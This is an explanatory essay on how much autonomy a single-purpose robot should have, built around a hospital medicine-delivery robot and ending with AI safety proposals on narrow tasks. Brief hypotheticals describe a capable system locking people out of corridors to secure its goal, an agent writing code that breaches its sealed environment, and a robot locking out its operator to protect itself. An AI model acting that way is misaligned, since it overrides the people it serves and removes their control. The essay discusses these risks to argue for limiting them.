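# Situated autonomy in robots: how much independent capability a machine should have beyond its primary task

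## What does autonomy mean for a robot?

Autonomy is a robot's ability to carry out a task using its own sensing and decisions, without a person directing each step. A robot vacuum cleaner has some autonomy, as does a cart that delivers medicines around a hospital. Situated autonomy is autonomy suited to the robot's situation, which includes its surroundings, the people present, their roles, and what they and the robot can each sense. Engineers disagree about how much autonomy a machine built for one job should have. Some would give it only what the job requires, since they would have to test, secure and answer for every extra ability. Others want it to have enough to look after itself and to hand control back to people smoothly when something goes wrong.

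People disagree about robot autonomy partly because they use the word to mean different things. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 500 papers from four conferences and journals in that field. In 238 of them, "autonomous" was just a label, as in "autonomous vehicle". Only 98 defined autonomy explicitly, and another 137 implied a definition. The most common meaning (178 papers) was that no human operates the robot while it runs, but 34 papers used the word to refer to the robot's cognitive abilities. Kim and colleagues cite one study which found that more autonomy led people to trust a robot more, and another which found that it led them to trust it less. They think both can be right, because the first seems to have measured how rarely a person intervened and the second how clever the robot was.

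### Autonomous from whom, and for what?

In *Autonomy Reconsidered*, Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz use a toaster to illustrate the usual distinction between automation and autonomy. A toaster that runs for a fixed time repeats the same action whether or not the bread burns, while one that senses the browning and stops has a little autonomy. Their second example, a clothes dryer, shows that a single machine can fall on either side of the distinction. The dryer adapts its heat to the load when it uses its moisture sensor, but it loses part of that ability when someone forces a fixed heat setting.

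Cristiano Castelfranchi, who studies the theory of software agents (programs that pursue goals), gave a more general account of autonomy in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995). He argued that autonomy is a relation, in which an agent is autonomous from either the stimuli in its environment or other agents. He also separated executive autonomy, which concerns how an agent pursues a goal, from motivational autonomy, which concerns the goals it has in the first place. In *Founding Autonomy*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004) made the relation more exact by stating that, for a given goal and a given resource needed to reach it, an agent is either autonomous from others or dependent on them. *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* explains that, under this theory, an agent can depend on another agent for one task and be autonomous from it in a different one.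 A description of a robot as autonomous is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the task, the environment and the other parties.

Goodrich and colleagues turn that into something one can count. They describe a task environment by its possible states, its starting states, its goal states, a rule for how states change, and a time limit. A robot is a piece of hardware plus the algorithm running on it. All the sequences of states that the robot's algorithm can produce within the time limit make up its behaviour potential, BP. The sequences that pass through a goal state make up its success potential, SP. The ratio of the two sizes is the robot's fulfilment:

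fulfilment = |SP| / |BP|

A fulfilment of 1 means that the robot succeeds from every starting state without help.

Their worked case is a thermostat wired to an air conditioner. It has no memory and can register only two conditions, a room below the set temperature and a room at or above it. It can do two things, switch the cooling on and switch it off. Its goal is a room no warmer than the setting within 20 minutes. Given enough time and a powerful enough air conditioner, every sequence ends in a cool room, so the thermostat scores a perfect 1. It needs nobody. It can also do almost nothing, because its behaviour potential is tiny. Any mobile robot that has ever got stuck behind a chair scores lower on fulfilment and has a far wider range of behaviour, which is why independence and breadth of capability need separate measures. (The proviso about the air conditioner matters too. Fit a feeble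 one and fulfilment drops, although nobody has touched the thermostat.)

A simulation in the same paper shows the dependence on surroundings more clearly. A robot had to cross a grid of 17 by 17 squares, with narrow passages between the walls, and its moves sometimes slipped in the wrong direction. When only 40 per cent of moves went as intended and the robot had 40 steps, none of 50 runs reached the far corner. When 90 per cent went as intended, with 60 steps and a policy that gave more weight to distant rewards, all 50 did. These two results do not isolate a cause, because three settings changed between them, but across a wider set of runs fulfilment rose with the time allowed and varied with both the algorithm and how often moves slipped. Each policy was optimal for the settings that produced it, including one that kept the robot in the open part of the grid because the passages carried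 too high a risk of hitting a wall.

Comparing the autonomy of two robots is also hard. Goodrich and colleagues rank one robot above another only if it succeeds everywhere the other does and somewhere else besides. In 50 trials in the slippery world, their best policy reached the goal much more often than their worst, but the worst succeeded once where the best failed, so neither has the higher level of autonomy by this definition. That seems a strict way to rank machines, and a buyer would surely prefer the one that usually works. But the definition reflects, as an average would not, that a robot with more autonomy overall may still need help where a simpler one succeeds.

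### A delivery robot in a hospital

A hospital might use a robot, a wheeled cabinet with locked drawers, to carry medicines from its pharmacy to the wards. A pharmacist loads the robot and picks a ward on its screen. The robot finds its way with a stored map and a laser scanner that measures the distance to walls and people, and it calls the lifts over a wireless link. Through the same link, a member of staff at a desk can see the robot's position and, if necessary, drive it by remote control. At the ward, a nurse opens the drawer with a badge, and the robot then returns to its base to charge. It shares the corridors with patients, visitors and porters pushing beds.

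For most of its day this robot runs under supervised autonomy, meaning it works alone while a person monitors it or answers its requests for help. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* illustrates the same pattern with a delivery robot that takes orders from people at intervals and works without oversight between them. In teleoperation, a person controls each of the robot's movements from a distance and has to concentrate for the whole task. The person at the desk switches to teleoperation only when the robot is stuck.

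The hospital bought the robot to carry medicines to the right ward, and this is its primary task. Supporting capabilities are abilities outside that task, such as avoiding stairs, calling for help or returning to base. A rough test is whether the robot would need the ability on a day when nothing goes wrong. It would still need to find its way, so navigation is part of the primary task. Detecting stairs is a supporting capability, because on such a day the map would keep the robot away from them and nobody would have moved the barrier. Calling for help is also a supporting capability, since the robot would have no need to do it.

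In borderline cases, the test can classify the same capability differently depending on where the robot works. Stopping for pedestrians is part of the task for a delivery robot in a hospital corridor, because the corridor is never empty for long and a robot that could not stop for people would rarely finish a delivery. In a closed service tunnel between two buildings, stopping for people is a supporting capability for the same robot, needed only on the rare day when a technician walks in.

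### What a robot can do and what it may do

The cabinet is mechanically able to open a drawer in the middle of a corridor, but the hospital permits it to do so only when an authorised badge is present. Authority is what a robot is permitted to decide, as distinct from what it is able to do, and a robot can have either without the other. The robot may be able to take a short cut past the operating theatres but have no permission to use it. Or the hospital may let it board any lift with room inside, even though its scanner cannot reliably tell a full lift from a half-empty one. The second mismatch is more worrying because it leaves the robot with a decision it is not equipped to make.

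Goodrich and colleagues report that the agent researcher Jeffrey Bradshaw and his co-workers distinguish self-sufficiency, an entity's capability to take care of itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. The delivery robot has a fair amount of self-sufficiency but very little self-directedness, because the pharmacist picks every destination. Most of the argument about single-purpose robots concerns machines like this one, which pursue goals set by people and differ in how much they handle themselves along the way.

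*Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a paper on robots in clinical care, recommends reporting four things in place of a single autonomy label: what the robot can sense, plan or execute; what its software can recommend or explain; how far the work can proceed without continuous input; and who sets the goals, approves risky actions, can override the system and stays accountable. Only the last is about authority, and a hospital could change it by rewriting a policy, without changing the robot. Inagaki and Sheridan hold that whether people should always keep the final say depends on the context, since human capabilities have limits and authority is tied to responsibility.

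### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known scale of autonomy came out of work under the sea. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, examined how people control remote underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms, and in particular how a person supervises a machine that does part of the work alone. Their ten levels, in the wording that later became standard, run roughly as follows:

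1. The person makes every decision and takes every action, with no help from the computer.
2. The computer lays out all the options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option, and the person can choose another.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
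8. The computer acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for it.
10. The computer decides and acts alone, ignoring the person.

Suppose a bed blocks the delivery robot's corridor and a longer route is open. At level 4, the robot proposes the detour to the desk and waits for a decision. At level 6, it announces the detour and takes it unless someone objects within, say, fifteen seconds. At level 7, it takes the detour and reports it afterwards. The robot's driving skill is the same in all three cases. Goodrich and colleagues point out that the scale assumes some level of capability and specifies who is responsible for starting, stopping or intervening in what the robot does. It is mostly a scale of authority, so a robot at level 10 may still be very bad at its job.

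Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, added a second dimension by dividing the work a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a review of farm robots, applies the ten-point scale to the last two stages, where the difference between proposing and acting is clearest.

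In the blocked corridor, the robot's level of autonomy can differ from stage to stage. It scans the corridor and identifies the obstacle as a bed without human help. The hospital may still want someone at the desk to approve any departure from the usual route, which puts the choice of action at level 5. Once someone approves the detour, the robot drives it alone. Neither "level 5" nor "highly autonomous" would accurately describe a robot that senses and drives by itself but needs approval to change its route. Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, arguing that automation changes what people do and does not merely replace it. Kim and colleagues, among other critics of the scale, dispute the assumption that a person's share of the work must shrink as the robot's grows.

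### Where the phrase "situated autonomy" comes from

Henry Hexmoor, another researcher on software agents, used the phrase as the title of a two-page paper for a workshop in Boston in July 2000. Hexmoor (2000), in *Situated Autonomy*, was not writing about how to build a robot for a job. He wanted to describe what happens when an agent with a goal has to choose its next action, and he limited autonomy to that moment, in contrast to a lasting trait of the agent. The definition in *Situated Autonomy* has the shape of a function:

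(agent, situation, goal) → stance towards the goal

Depending on this stance, the agent may then abandon the goal, adopt it as entirely its own, make it a goal for another agent, or share it with others and carry part of the responsibility. Responsibility here means how much effort the agent is willing to spend on achieving the goal. A companion paper, *A Cognitive Model of Situated Autonomy* (Hexmoor, 2001), also treats situated autonomy as part of selecting an action, and derives its degree from its cognitive ingredients.

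In the hospital, the goal is a delivery to the fourth floor and the situation is a lift out of service. The robot might drop the delivery, wait for the lift, pass the job to a porter, or carry the medicines as far as the stairs and have a nurse come down for them. The next morning, with the lift working, the robot, though itself unchanged, would take a different stance toward the same goal, which means that its autonomy in Hexmoor's sense would have changed.

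Hexmoor also thought of autonomy as a social notion. In a passage that Goodrich and colleagues quote, he calls a device autonomous when it faithfully carries a person's preferences and acts on them, which is far from independence. Castelfranchi's theory of autonomy was built on an agent's dependence on others for resources it lacks. As chair of a panel at the same Boston workshop, he wrote in *Again on Agents’ Autonomy* (2001) that his theory was "rather close" to the views of Hexmoor and a third researcher, Barber, and hoped that the field could now settle on a shared definition. That hope looks optimistic in hindsight, because Goodrich and colleagues place a definition by Barber and her co-workers among those that reject the social notion altogether. In that definition, autonomy means that no other agent intervenes in an agent's decisions about how to pursue its goals.

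The phrase reached a wider public in 2009, when Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University, and David Woods of Ohio State University, who studies how people work with machines, proposed three laws of responsible robotics to replace the ones in Isaac Asimov's science fiction. Ohio State News' *Want responsible robotics?* printed both sets. The third new law calls for designers to give a robot "sufficient situated autonomy" to protect itself, provided that control still passes smoothly to others. Murphy and Woods did not cite Hexmoor, and there is no good reason to think that they took the phrase from him. They used it for something a designer must supply in adequate quantity before the robot goes to work, whereas Hexmoor used it for something an agent works out afresh at each choice. In both uses, the right amount depends on more than the machine itself.

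### A ceiling and a floor

If the right amount of autonomy depends on the situation, the situation can set either a maximum or a minimum. The minimal-autonomy principle sets a maximum by holding that a robot should have no more autonomy than its primary task requires. Under this principle, a cabinet that carries medicines should not hold conversations or learn new routes by exploring the building, because its task requires neither. Murphy and Woods used the idea to set a minimum instead, so that a robot needs enough autonomy to cope with what it will meet, including things unrelated to its primary task.

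The two readings often agree. A robot that cannot find the ward fails both, and few defenders of the ceiling would object to one that detects stairs. They differ when, for example, the delivery robot loses its wireless link in a lift and the doors open on the wrong floor. A robot with only the autonomy that an ordinary delivery needs will stay where it is and block the lift until someone comes. One built to the floor reading might back out, park against a wall and show a telephone number on its screen. A defender of the ceiling can answer that the hospital now has another behaviour to test, and that a robot able to leave a lift unsupervised can carry a cabinet full of opioids onto the wrong ward.

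Some of this dispute is about how to describe the robot's job. "Carry medicines to the ward" does not require the robot to back out of a lift, but "carry medicines to the ward without obstructing the hospital" does, so a robot limited to what its job requires could still have that ability. Another part is about authority. The hospital could give the robot the ability to back out of a lift but permit its use only when the link has been down for a minute and the floor is on an approved list. That might satisfy someone who objects to the extra authority, but it would not satisfy someone who objects to the extra software, which can fail or give an attacker a way in.

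## Why give a robot no more autonomy than its task needs?

The objection to a delivery robot that can back itself out of a lift was that the hospital would have to test another behaviour, and that the robot might carry opioids onto the wrong ward. The general argument for the minimal-autonomy principle has six premises, drawn from different fields, about any ability that the robot's primary task does not need.

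1. Someone has to test the ability, both alone and in combination with everything else the robot does.
2. An attacker or a software fault can make use of it.
3. People near the robot will find the robot harder to predict.
4. After an accident, it will be harder to establish who should answer for what the robot did.
5. The ability costs money to build and maintain.
6. It brings no benefit large enough to outweigh all this.

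The conclusion is that the designer should leave the ability out. Hardly anyone disputes the first five premises, which establish only that extra abilities have drawbacks, though some are much larger than others. Most of the disagreement is about the sixth. It is less obvious than the phrase "does not need" can make it sound, because a robot that never has to detect stairs on an ordinary day may badly need to on an unusual one.

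Some designers reach the same conclusion for reasons of taste as much as safety. In Robohub's *What is good robot design?* (2016), the trade association Silicon Valley Robotics borrowed the word "less" from the last of industrial designer Dieter Rams's ten principles. It took this to mean that robots should have no extra features or unnecessary interactions with people, and added that a humanoid is not always the best robot for a job.

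### Testing

Suppose the delivery robot has five skills: following a corridor, riding a lift, docking at a ward, waiting, and returning to base. These need testing in sequence as well as alone, because a robot that docks perfectly after following a corridor may dock crookedly after a lift ride, having lost track of its exact position. A careful tester might try every sequence of three skills. Any of the five can fill each place, so there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 sequences. With twenty skills, four times as many, there are 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 sequences, which is 64 times as many.

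Trying each sequence once shows very little about reliability. Suppose the hospital wants evidence that the robot fails on fewer than 1 mission in 10,000. If the true failure rate is p, and missions are independent of each other, the probability of n missions in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, a robot that really did fail once in 10,000 missions must have no more than a 5 per cent chance of passing the test by luck:

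(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

The hospital therefore needs about 30,000 missions without a failure. At 40 deliveries a day, one robot would take just over two years to complete them. If it fails once, the total needed to support the same claim rises to about 47,000. If engineers then change the software to fix the fault, strictly speaking, they should start again, because the earlier missions tested the old software.

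A campaign of 30,000 missions samples whatever the robot meets in its work, so it tests all the common sequences at once and need not be repeated for each of the 8,000. But it tests rare sequences very little. A sequence that comes up once in 5,000 missions will appear about six times in 30,000, and six trials without a failure are compatible, at the same level of confidence, with a failure rate as high as 39 per cent. This is a serious problem for supporting capabilities, because the robot uses most of them only when something has gone wrong, so field testing exercises them least.

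*Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use in Hazardous Environments* (2021) is a white paper by Luckcuck and colleagues on robots for places such as radioactive sites. They accept that physical testing will struggle to be exhaustive, and recommend combining it with simulation and with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a program has a given property. They also favour starting with a remote-controlled machine and automating only a few tasks or decisions at a time, partly because this makes each step easier to verify. Both recommendations are consistent with giving a robot no more autonomy than its task needs.

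The count of sequences overstates the testing burden in one respect, because designers can control where a new skill appears. Adding a sixth skill to the original five raises the total from 125 to 216, which is 91 new sequences. If the robot can use the new skill only as its last step, as with parking against a wall and calling for help, it adds only 25. Luckcuck and colleagues also suggest writing down, for each task, what must be true before it starts and after it ends. If engineers can show that every skill leaves the robot in a condition that the next skill can start from, they can check twenty skills and the transitions between them instead of 8,000 sequences. Such a proof covers only the conditions the engineers described, and they may have left out a wet floor. Still, the difficulty of testing seems a much stronger argument against an ability that the robot can use at any moment, such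 as choosing its own routes, than against a fallback that ends the mission.

### Security

Computer security has a version of this principle. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) proposed that every program and user of a shared computer should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", a principle they called least privilege. They argued that it limits the damage from an accident or error, reduces the number of ways privileged programs can interact, and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. One of their examples is an airline that lets a reservation agent book and cancel seats but not print a passenger list, so that police who want the list have to ask the right manager.

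For the medicine cabinet, least privilege means that the navigation software should have no control over the drawer locks. An attacker who takes control of navigation through the wireless link could drive the robot into a storeroom but could not open its drawers. Luckcuck and colleagues warn that a security failure can cause a safety failure, and this attacker could still drive the robot into a patient.

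However, least privilege limits what a robot is permitted to do and has little bearing on what it is able to do. A hospital could comply with it fully while running a very capable robot, provided that each ability had the right permissions. The case for limiting the abilities themselves comes from another principle on Saltzer and Schroeder's list, economy of mechanism, which is the advice to keep a design as simple and small as possible. They reason that normal use does not expose flaws that allow improper access, because normal users do not try improper routes. Finding these flaws requires inspecting the software line by line, which works only if there is not too much of it. If the hospital switches off a conversation feature, the feature's software is still on the robot and someone still has to inspect it.

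Saltzer and Schroeder thought that economy mattered most for the protective parts of a system, so a designer could keep the part that guards the motors and locks very small and let the rest grow. Luckcuck and colleagues recommend something similar for machine learning, whose workings are hard to analyse. They would place a simpler "governor" between the learned component and the rest of the robot to check the component's output before anything moves. The extra abilities then matter less to security, as long as the governor catches every command that could do harm. Such commands are easy to specify for a drawer lock, but much harder for movement through a crowded corridor, where the same command may be safe at one moment and dangerous a second later.

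Another of the eight principles transfers badly to robots. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended that a system refuse access unless a rule permits it, because a mistake in the rules will then usually cause a refusal, which is safe and which users soon notice. A robot that refuses to move is also easy to notice, but it may not be safe if it is standing in a lift that a patient needs. Saltzer and Schroeder presented their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so a designer may depart from one after reviewing the design carefully.

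### Predictability

Luckcuck and colleagues compare three kinds of robot vacuum cleaner. An automatic one follows the same path around the room every time. An adaptive one might spend longer on the dirtiest area. An autonomous one could do either, but it could also decide not to clean, because someone in the house is asleep or because it would be more efficient to wait until everyone is out. An owner who comes home to a dirty floor can be fairly sure that an automatic cleaner has broken down, but an autonomous one could have left the floor dirty for several reasons, most of which are not faults.

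The sets that Goodrich and colleagues defined make it possible to state this more exactly. Surplus behaviour is whatever lies in a robot's behaviour potential (BP) but outside its success potential (SP), or in other words every run that misses the goal:

surplus = BP \ SP

Goodrich and colleagues treat the size of this set as a measure of how much help the robot needs. A defender of minimal autonomy might instead treat it as a measure of what can go wrong, and so prefer a design with as little surplus as possible. Fulfilment, the ratio of SP to BP, would then be a safety score.

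Their own grid world shows why this does not work. In the slippery version, no run reached the far corner, so everything the robot did was surplus. The designers had set a reward of 2 for reaching the corner and a penalty of 1 for each move towards a wall, and the robot failed because its best policy was to stay clear of the walls. In the easier version, a run that bumped into several walls on the way to the corner would still have counted as a complete success.

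Harm therefore needs a separate count. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital simulates 1,000 deliveries with each of two versions of its robot. The plain version completes 950 and stops harmlessly during the other 50. The second version, which can leave lifts unsupervised and choose its own detours, completes 990. In 4 of these it knocks into someone, and in 3 of its 10 failures it ends up on the wrong ward with its drawers full. Fulfilment rises from 0.95 to 0.99 and the surplus falls from 50 runs to 10, but the number of harmful runs rises from none to seven.

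The definitions allow a partial fix. Goodrich and colleagues say that a goal can include conditions that must hold throughout the task, and "touches nobody" could be one of them. The 4 collisions would then count as failures, and the second robot's fulfilment would drop to 0.986. That is still higher than the plain robot's, because a robot that has stopped in a corridor lowers fulfilment as much as one that is loose on the wrong ward.

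The same sets can also show whether an ability is surplus to the task. It is surplus if removing it does not shrink the success potential. If backing out of a lift lets the robot complete deliveries that it would otherwise abandon, the ability counts as part of the task. If the robot only backs out, parks and displays a telephone number, no extra delivery succeeds, so the ability is surplus even though it frees the lift. An ability can therefore prevent harm without adding to the robot's success at its task, which counts against the sixth premise, at least for abilities of this kind.

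### Accountability

The best-known argument for keeping responsibility with people is *Robots Should Be Slaves*, by the AI researcher Joanna Bryson (2010). Bryson explained the title to mean that robots should be "servants you own", and that nobody should think of them as persons. People design, manufacture and own robots, and determine their goals, if only by deciding how the robots will learn, so responsibility for a robot should work as it does for any other tool. The operator is normally at fault for damage, and the manufacturer may be if the machine was badly made. Bryson compared blaming a robot to blaming the privates at Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American soldiers abused detainees, when the ultimate responsibility lay with the chain of command.

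Bryson was also in the group that wrote five principles of robotics for the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British funding body. The group drafted them in 2010, put them online in 2011, and formally published them as *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017). Alan Winfield, a member of the group, posted a short version on his website as *draft ethical principles of robotics*. The second principle is that humans, not robots, are responsible agents, and the fifth is that each robot should have a person with legal responsibility for it. According to *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (Bryson, 2016), the academics involved agreed that the greatest moral hazard was the charisma of robots. People are so eager to identify with machines that a company or government could present a robot as the responsible party.

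Neither Bryson nor the EPSRC group puts a limit on what a robot should be able to do, so their arguments are not a case for minimal autonomy. The first EPSRC principle calls robots "multi-use tools", and *Principles of Robotics* compares them to knives, which can spread butter or stab people. Bryson accepts that an autonomous robot has its own motivations and ways of making decisions, but she argues that people chose them and remain answerable for the results, however capable the robot is.

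The remaining difficulty in the fourth premise is practical. If the delivery robot stays in the lift and someone trips over it, an investigator has few people to question. If it leaves the lift and hits someone, the investigator may have to consider the software supplier, whoever updated the map, and the manager who approved the floor. This is a reason to keep good records and to name a responsible person in advance, as the fifth EPSRC principle requires. It justifies removing the robot's ability to leave the lift only if the records would not be good enough to show who was responsible.

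One of Bryson's examples even counts against limiting a robot's autonomy to what its task needs. She describes an unstaffed railway station that may sell tickets in more languages than a small rural station could otherwise offer. When a train fails to make its scheduled stop at six on a Sunday morning, nobody is there to apologise or arrange a taxi to the airport. Bryson uses the case to show how automation can reduce a company's responsibility for its service from what a person could reasonably do to what a machine can do. But the ticket machine has all the autonomy it needs to sell tickets. The passenger is stranded because the company replaced a member of staff with a machine that does only the job's listed duties.

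The philosopher Paula Boddington (2016) observes in *EPSRC principles of robotics* that if humans are responsible and robots are not, using a robot means replacing a responsible agent with a machine that is not responsible. This is true of a minimal robot as well as an elaborate one. She adds that how people understand safety depends on how they describe the task, and that a robot's exact task within a complex system may be hard to identify. This second point is a problem for the principle of giving a robot no more autonomy than its task needs, which assumes that someone can say what the task is. A human porter who carries medicines will also notice a patient lying on the floor, and the hospital may not realize that this was part of the job until after it has bought the robot.

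In *Robots are not just tools*, Prescott (2017) objects to the EPSRC view on different grounds, arguing that it too readily assumes we know the limits of future machines. This is a fair point about the long term, but it gives a hospital little reason to treat a robotic cabinet on wheels as more than a tool.

### Cost, usefulness and adaptability

An extra ability costs money when the hospital buys the robot, and again whenever anyone modifies the robot. Luckcuck and colleagues recommend assessing each modification against the original design and the evidence from the original checks, so that the robot keeps its safety properties. The assessment has to cover the extra ability each time, even if nobody uses it.

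Leaving an ability out also creates work, mostly for staff. Suppose a hospital's ten robots make 400 deliveries a day, 5 per cent of them get stuck, and each rescue takes ten minutes. Staff then spend 200 minutes a day on rescues. A new ability that reduces the proportion that get stuck to 1 per cent would save 160 minutes of staff time a day, which may well cover the cost of testing it.

Goodrich and colleagues describe this exchange in terms of success potentials. When a person helps a robot, the robot can achieve more but the person can achieve less elsewhere. If the robot can do everything alone, full autonomy gives the best joint result. In another of their cases, the robot cannot do everything alone. It then succeeds most often if it asks before acting, but the robot and the person together achieve most if the robot acts first and reports afterwards, because this takes less of the person's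 attention. These cases are hypothetical, but they show that the setting with the fewest robot failures need not be the best one for the hospital.

Pianca and Santucci (2022), in *Interdependence as the key for an ethical artificial autonomy*, object that narrow robots cannot adapt. They concede that highly autonomous robots could damage property, injure people or even kill them. But they call it a feeble response to confine robots to situations that people can completely describe and control, because this gives up the autonomy that was the point of the project. They think robots are worth building for their versatility, their ability to work in unknown settings and find unexpected solutions, and more efficient cooperation. They also doubt that rules written in advance could cover every situation a robot will meet among people.

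The charge of contradiction seems weak for a robot with a single job, since the hospital wants its medicines delivered and does not care about autonomy for its own sake. The point about incomplete lists is stronger, but how strong depends on the job. Engineers can describe one building's corridors, lifts and wards fairly completely. This is much harder for a robot that helps in people's homes, because every home is different and the residents keep moving things.

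Pianca and Santucci want robots to learn what is appropriate through continual interaction with people. This conflicts with the advice of Luckcuck and colleagues that developers should avoid systems that keep modifying their own behaviour after deployment unless absolutely necessary. Once a robot learns something new, its earlier test results describe it less accurately. After 30,000 clean missions, even a useful lesson would weaken the evidence the hospital collected over two years. Testing therefore gives the least assurance in the jobs where adaptability is most valuable, and the minimal-autonomy principle does not settle what to do about those jobs. The conflict is sharper for robots that run on general-purpose learned models.

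### Narrow tasks as a safety strategy for AI

Researchers who worry about very capable AI have made similar arguments about software. In the mid-2010s, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a task-directed AI on the website Arbital. It would follow a series of orders from people. Each order would be limited in space, time and effort, so a modest amount of work would complete it and doing more would gain nothing. He contrasted this with an AI that pursues open-ended goals on its own judgement. The designers of a task-directed AI would not have to specify everything that people value, and people could check the results of one order before giving the next.

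The main difficulty is that limiting a system's task does not by itself limit the means it uses. A very capable system told to deliver one box might raise its chance of success from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent by locking everyone else out of the corridors. To rule this out, the designers would have to define "limited effort" and "few side effects" precisely, and Yudkowsky presented both as open problems. The delivery robot avoids the difficulty only because it cannot work out that locking the doors would help. Much of the safety of minimal autonomy in ordinary robots comes from this limited ability, and a task-directed AI would have to be made safe without it.

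In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that AI could reach a very high level of general ability as a collection of narrow services, each doing a bounded job with bounded resources. One service might translate, another might design a circuit, and others would develop new services. On this account, broadly useful AI doesn't require a single agent with broad autonomy.

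One objection is that twenty narrow services also make 8,000 sequences of three, and a chain of services can do things that no one tested in any one of them. Someone or something also has to decide which service runs next. People may be too slow to do this for much of the work, and a service that did it would have much of the autonomy that the design was meant to avoid. Customers may also prefer one agent that does the whole job, since every handover takes time and loses information. For these reasons, Drexler's proposal is more persuasive about what people could build than about what they will choose.

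*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face, ranks AI systems on five levels by how much of a program's operation the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between branches of the program; at the third, it selects tools and their inputs; and at the fourth, it decides whether and how to continue through many steps. Developers determine which functions exist at all four of these levels, but at the highest level the model writes and runs new code.

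Mitchell and colleagues then consider how more autonomy affects fourteen values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. They find that the risk rises for nine of them, and that both benefits and risks can grow for the other five, such as efficiency and assistance to users. They reason from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports, and do not measure how often harm occurs. On safety, they argue that actions that seem safe one at a time could combine in harmful ways, which resembles the problem with sequences of skills. They also cite a 1980 incident in which American computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and people found the error by checking one warning system against another.

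Mitchell and colleagues object only to full autonomy, and think semi-autonomous systems can offer a better balance of benefit and risk. Supporters of full autonomy reply that it could help solve problems such as hunger and climate change, or teach us about human intelligence. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control over even the most general AI, and that they see no clear benefit in giving up all control. This answer is reasonable, but it leaves open how much usefulness people would lose by stopping just short of full autonomy.

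Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy inconsistently. Their text describes a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and execute its own code "beyond predefined constraints", but their scale of levels omits that condition and puts any model that creates and runs new code at the top. A programming assistant that writes a script and runs it in a sealed test environment is therefore fully autonomous by the scale but not by the text. The same assistant would be far more dangerous with access to a hospital's network, although its ability would be identical. This suggests that they mainly need a rule about authority, close to least privilege, which a very capable system could satisfy as long as its environment stayed sealed. But it may not stay sealed because, as they note, an agent that can write and run new code can open breaches that its developers did not foresee.

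## What must a robot be able to do beyond its primary task?

The argument for minimal autonomy assumes that abilities outside a robot's task are not useful enough to justify adding them. Murphy and Woods disagreed about some of these abilities when they wrote their laws of responsible robotics. In CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* (2009), a post for a rescue-robotics centre, Murphy explained what prompted the laws. Her fieldwork with rescue robots had convinced her that a poor match with their users held the robots back more than poor locomotion, sensing or communications did. It also annoyed her that other researchers treated Asimov's fictional laws as a standard for real machines. One had told the press that a robot obeyed the law against injuring people because it avoided them, when it actually avoided sources of heat.

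Murphy insisted on three laws that mirrored Asimov's to make a point, but she agreed with Woods that anyone who really wanted laws would do better to start from scratch. The exact wording therefore matters less than the engineering advice behind it.

### Three laws and a minimum

Asimov's robots must not harm people, must obey them, and must protect themselves, in that order of priority. In paraphrase, the replacements are:

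1. People may not deploy a robot unless they and the robot, as a working system, meet the strictest safety and ethical requirements that the law and their profession set.
2. A robot's responses to people must suit their roles.
3. A robot must have enough situated autonomy to protect itself, provided that control can still pass smoothly to others and the first two laws hold.

Asimov left safety to the robot's judgement, but Murphy and Woods make it the responsibility of the people who build and deploy the robot. They do so partly because the law treats a robot as a product and partly because robots cannot reliably recognise people, let alone their intentions. Bryson too kept responsibility with people, but Murphy and Woods also set out what a robot should be able to do.

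The word "sufficient" in Murphy and Woods's third law sets only a minimum, so extra ability does not break the law as long as control still passes smoothly. Their first law does limit extra ability, because an untested ability would not meet the professional standards it requires, which include failure analysis, emergency checklists and a recorder like an aircraft's black box. They also want designers to deal with safety before adding more interesting hardware and software. Murphy and Woods would start with the abilities that keep the robot out of trouble, whereas a defender of minimal autonomy starts from the task.

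They suggest a way to determine how much autonomy is sufficient, but do not specify an amount. Designers should identify the situations in which the robot knows more or can do more than the person in charge, for instance because the video arrives late or the robot can sense something the person cannot. The robot should be able to act on its own in those situations.

The condition about control rules out some forms of self-protection. Woods told Ohio State News that nobody wants a robot to drive off a ledge, unless a person needs it to. The robot should therefore stop at the edge by default, and the right person should be able to take over and drive it off. A robot that survived by locking out its operator would break the third law. (Whether a robot should ever resist being stopped is a separate question.)

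### Guarded motion

Murphy and Woods's main example of too little autonomy was the bomb-disposal robot. Its designers left every safety decision to a remote operator, who sees the scene after a delay and through a poor interface, and may be tired, overloaded or stressed. They compared this to making an astronaut on another planet ask mission control for permission to duck. By contrast, a cheap robot vacuum cleaner can detect stairs and avoid falling down them, although many expensive commercial robots of the time could not fully protect themselves.

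The remedy they recommended, guarded motion, dates from the 1960s. A person drives the robot, but onboard software blocks any command that would cause a collision, break a speed limit or take the robot outside its permitted area, unless the person explicitly overrides it. By the late 1980s, roboticists had built the same idea into reflexes that a robot could carry out by itself.

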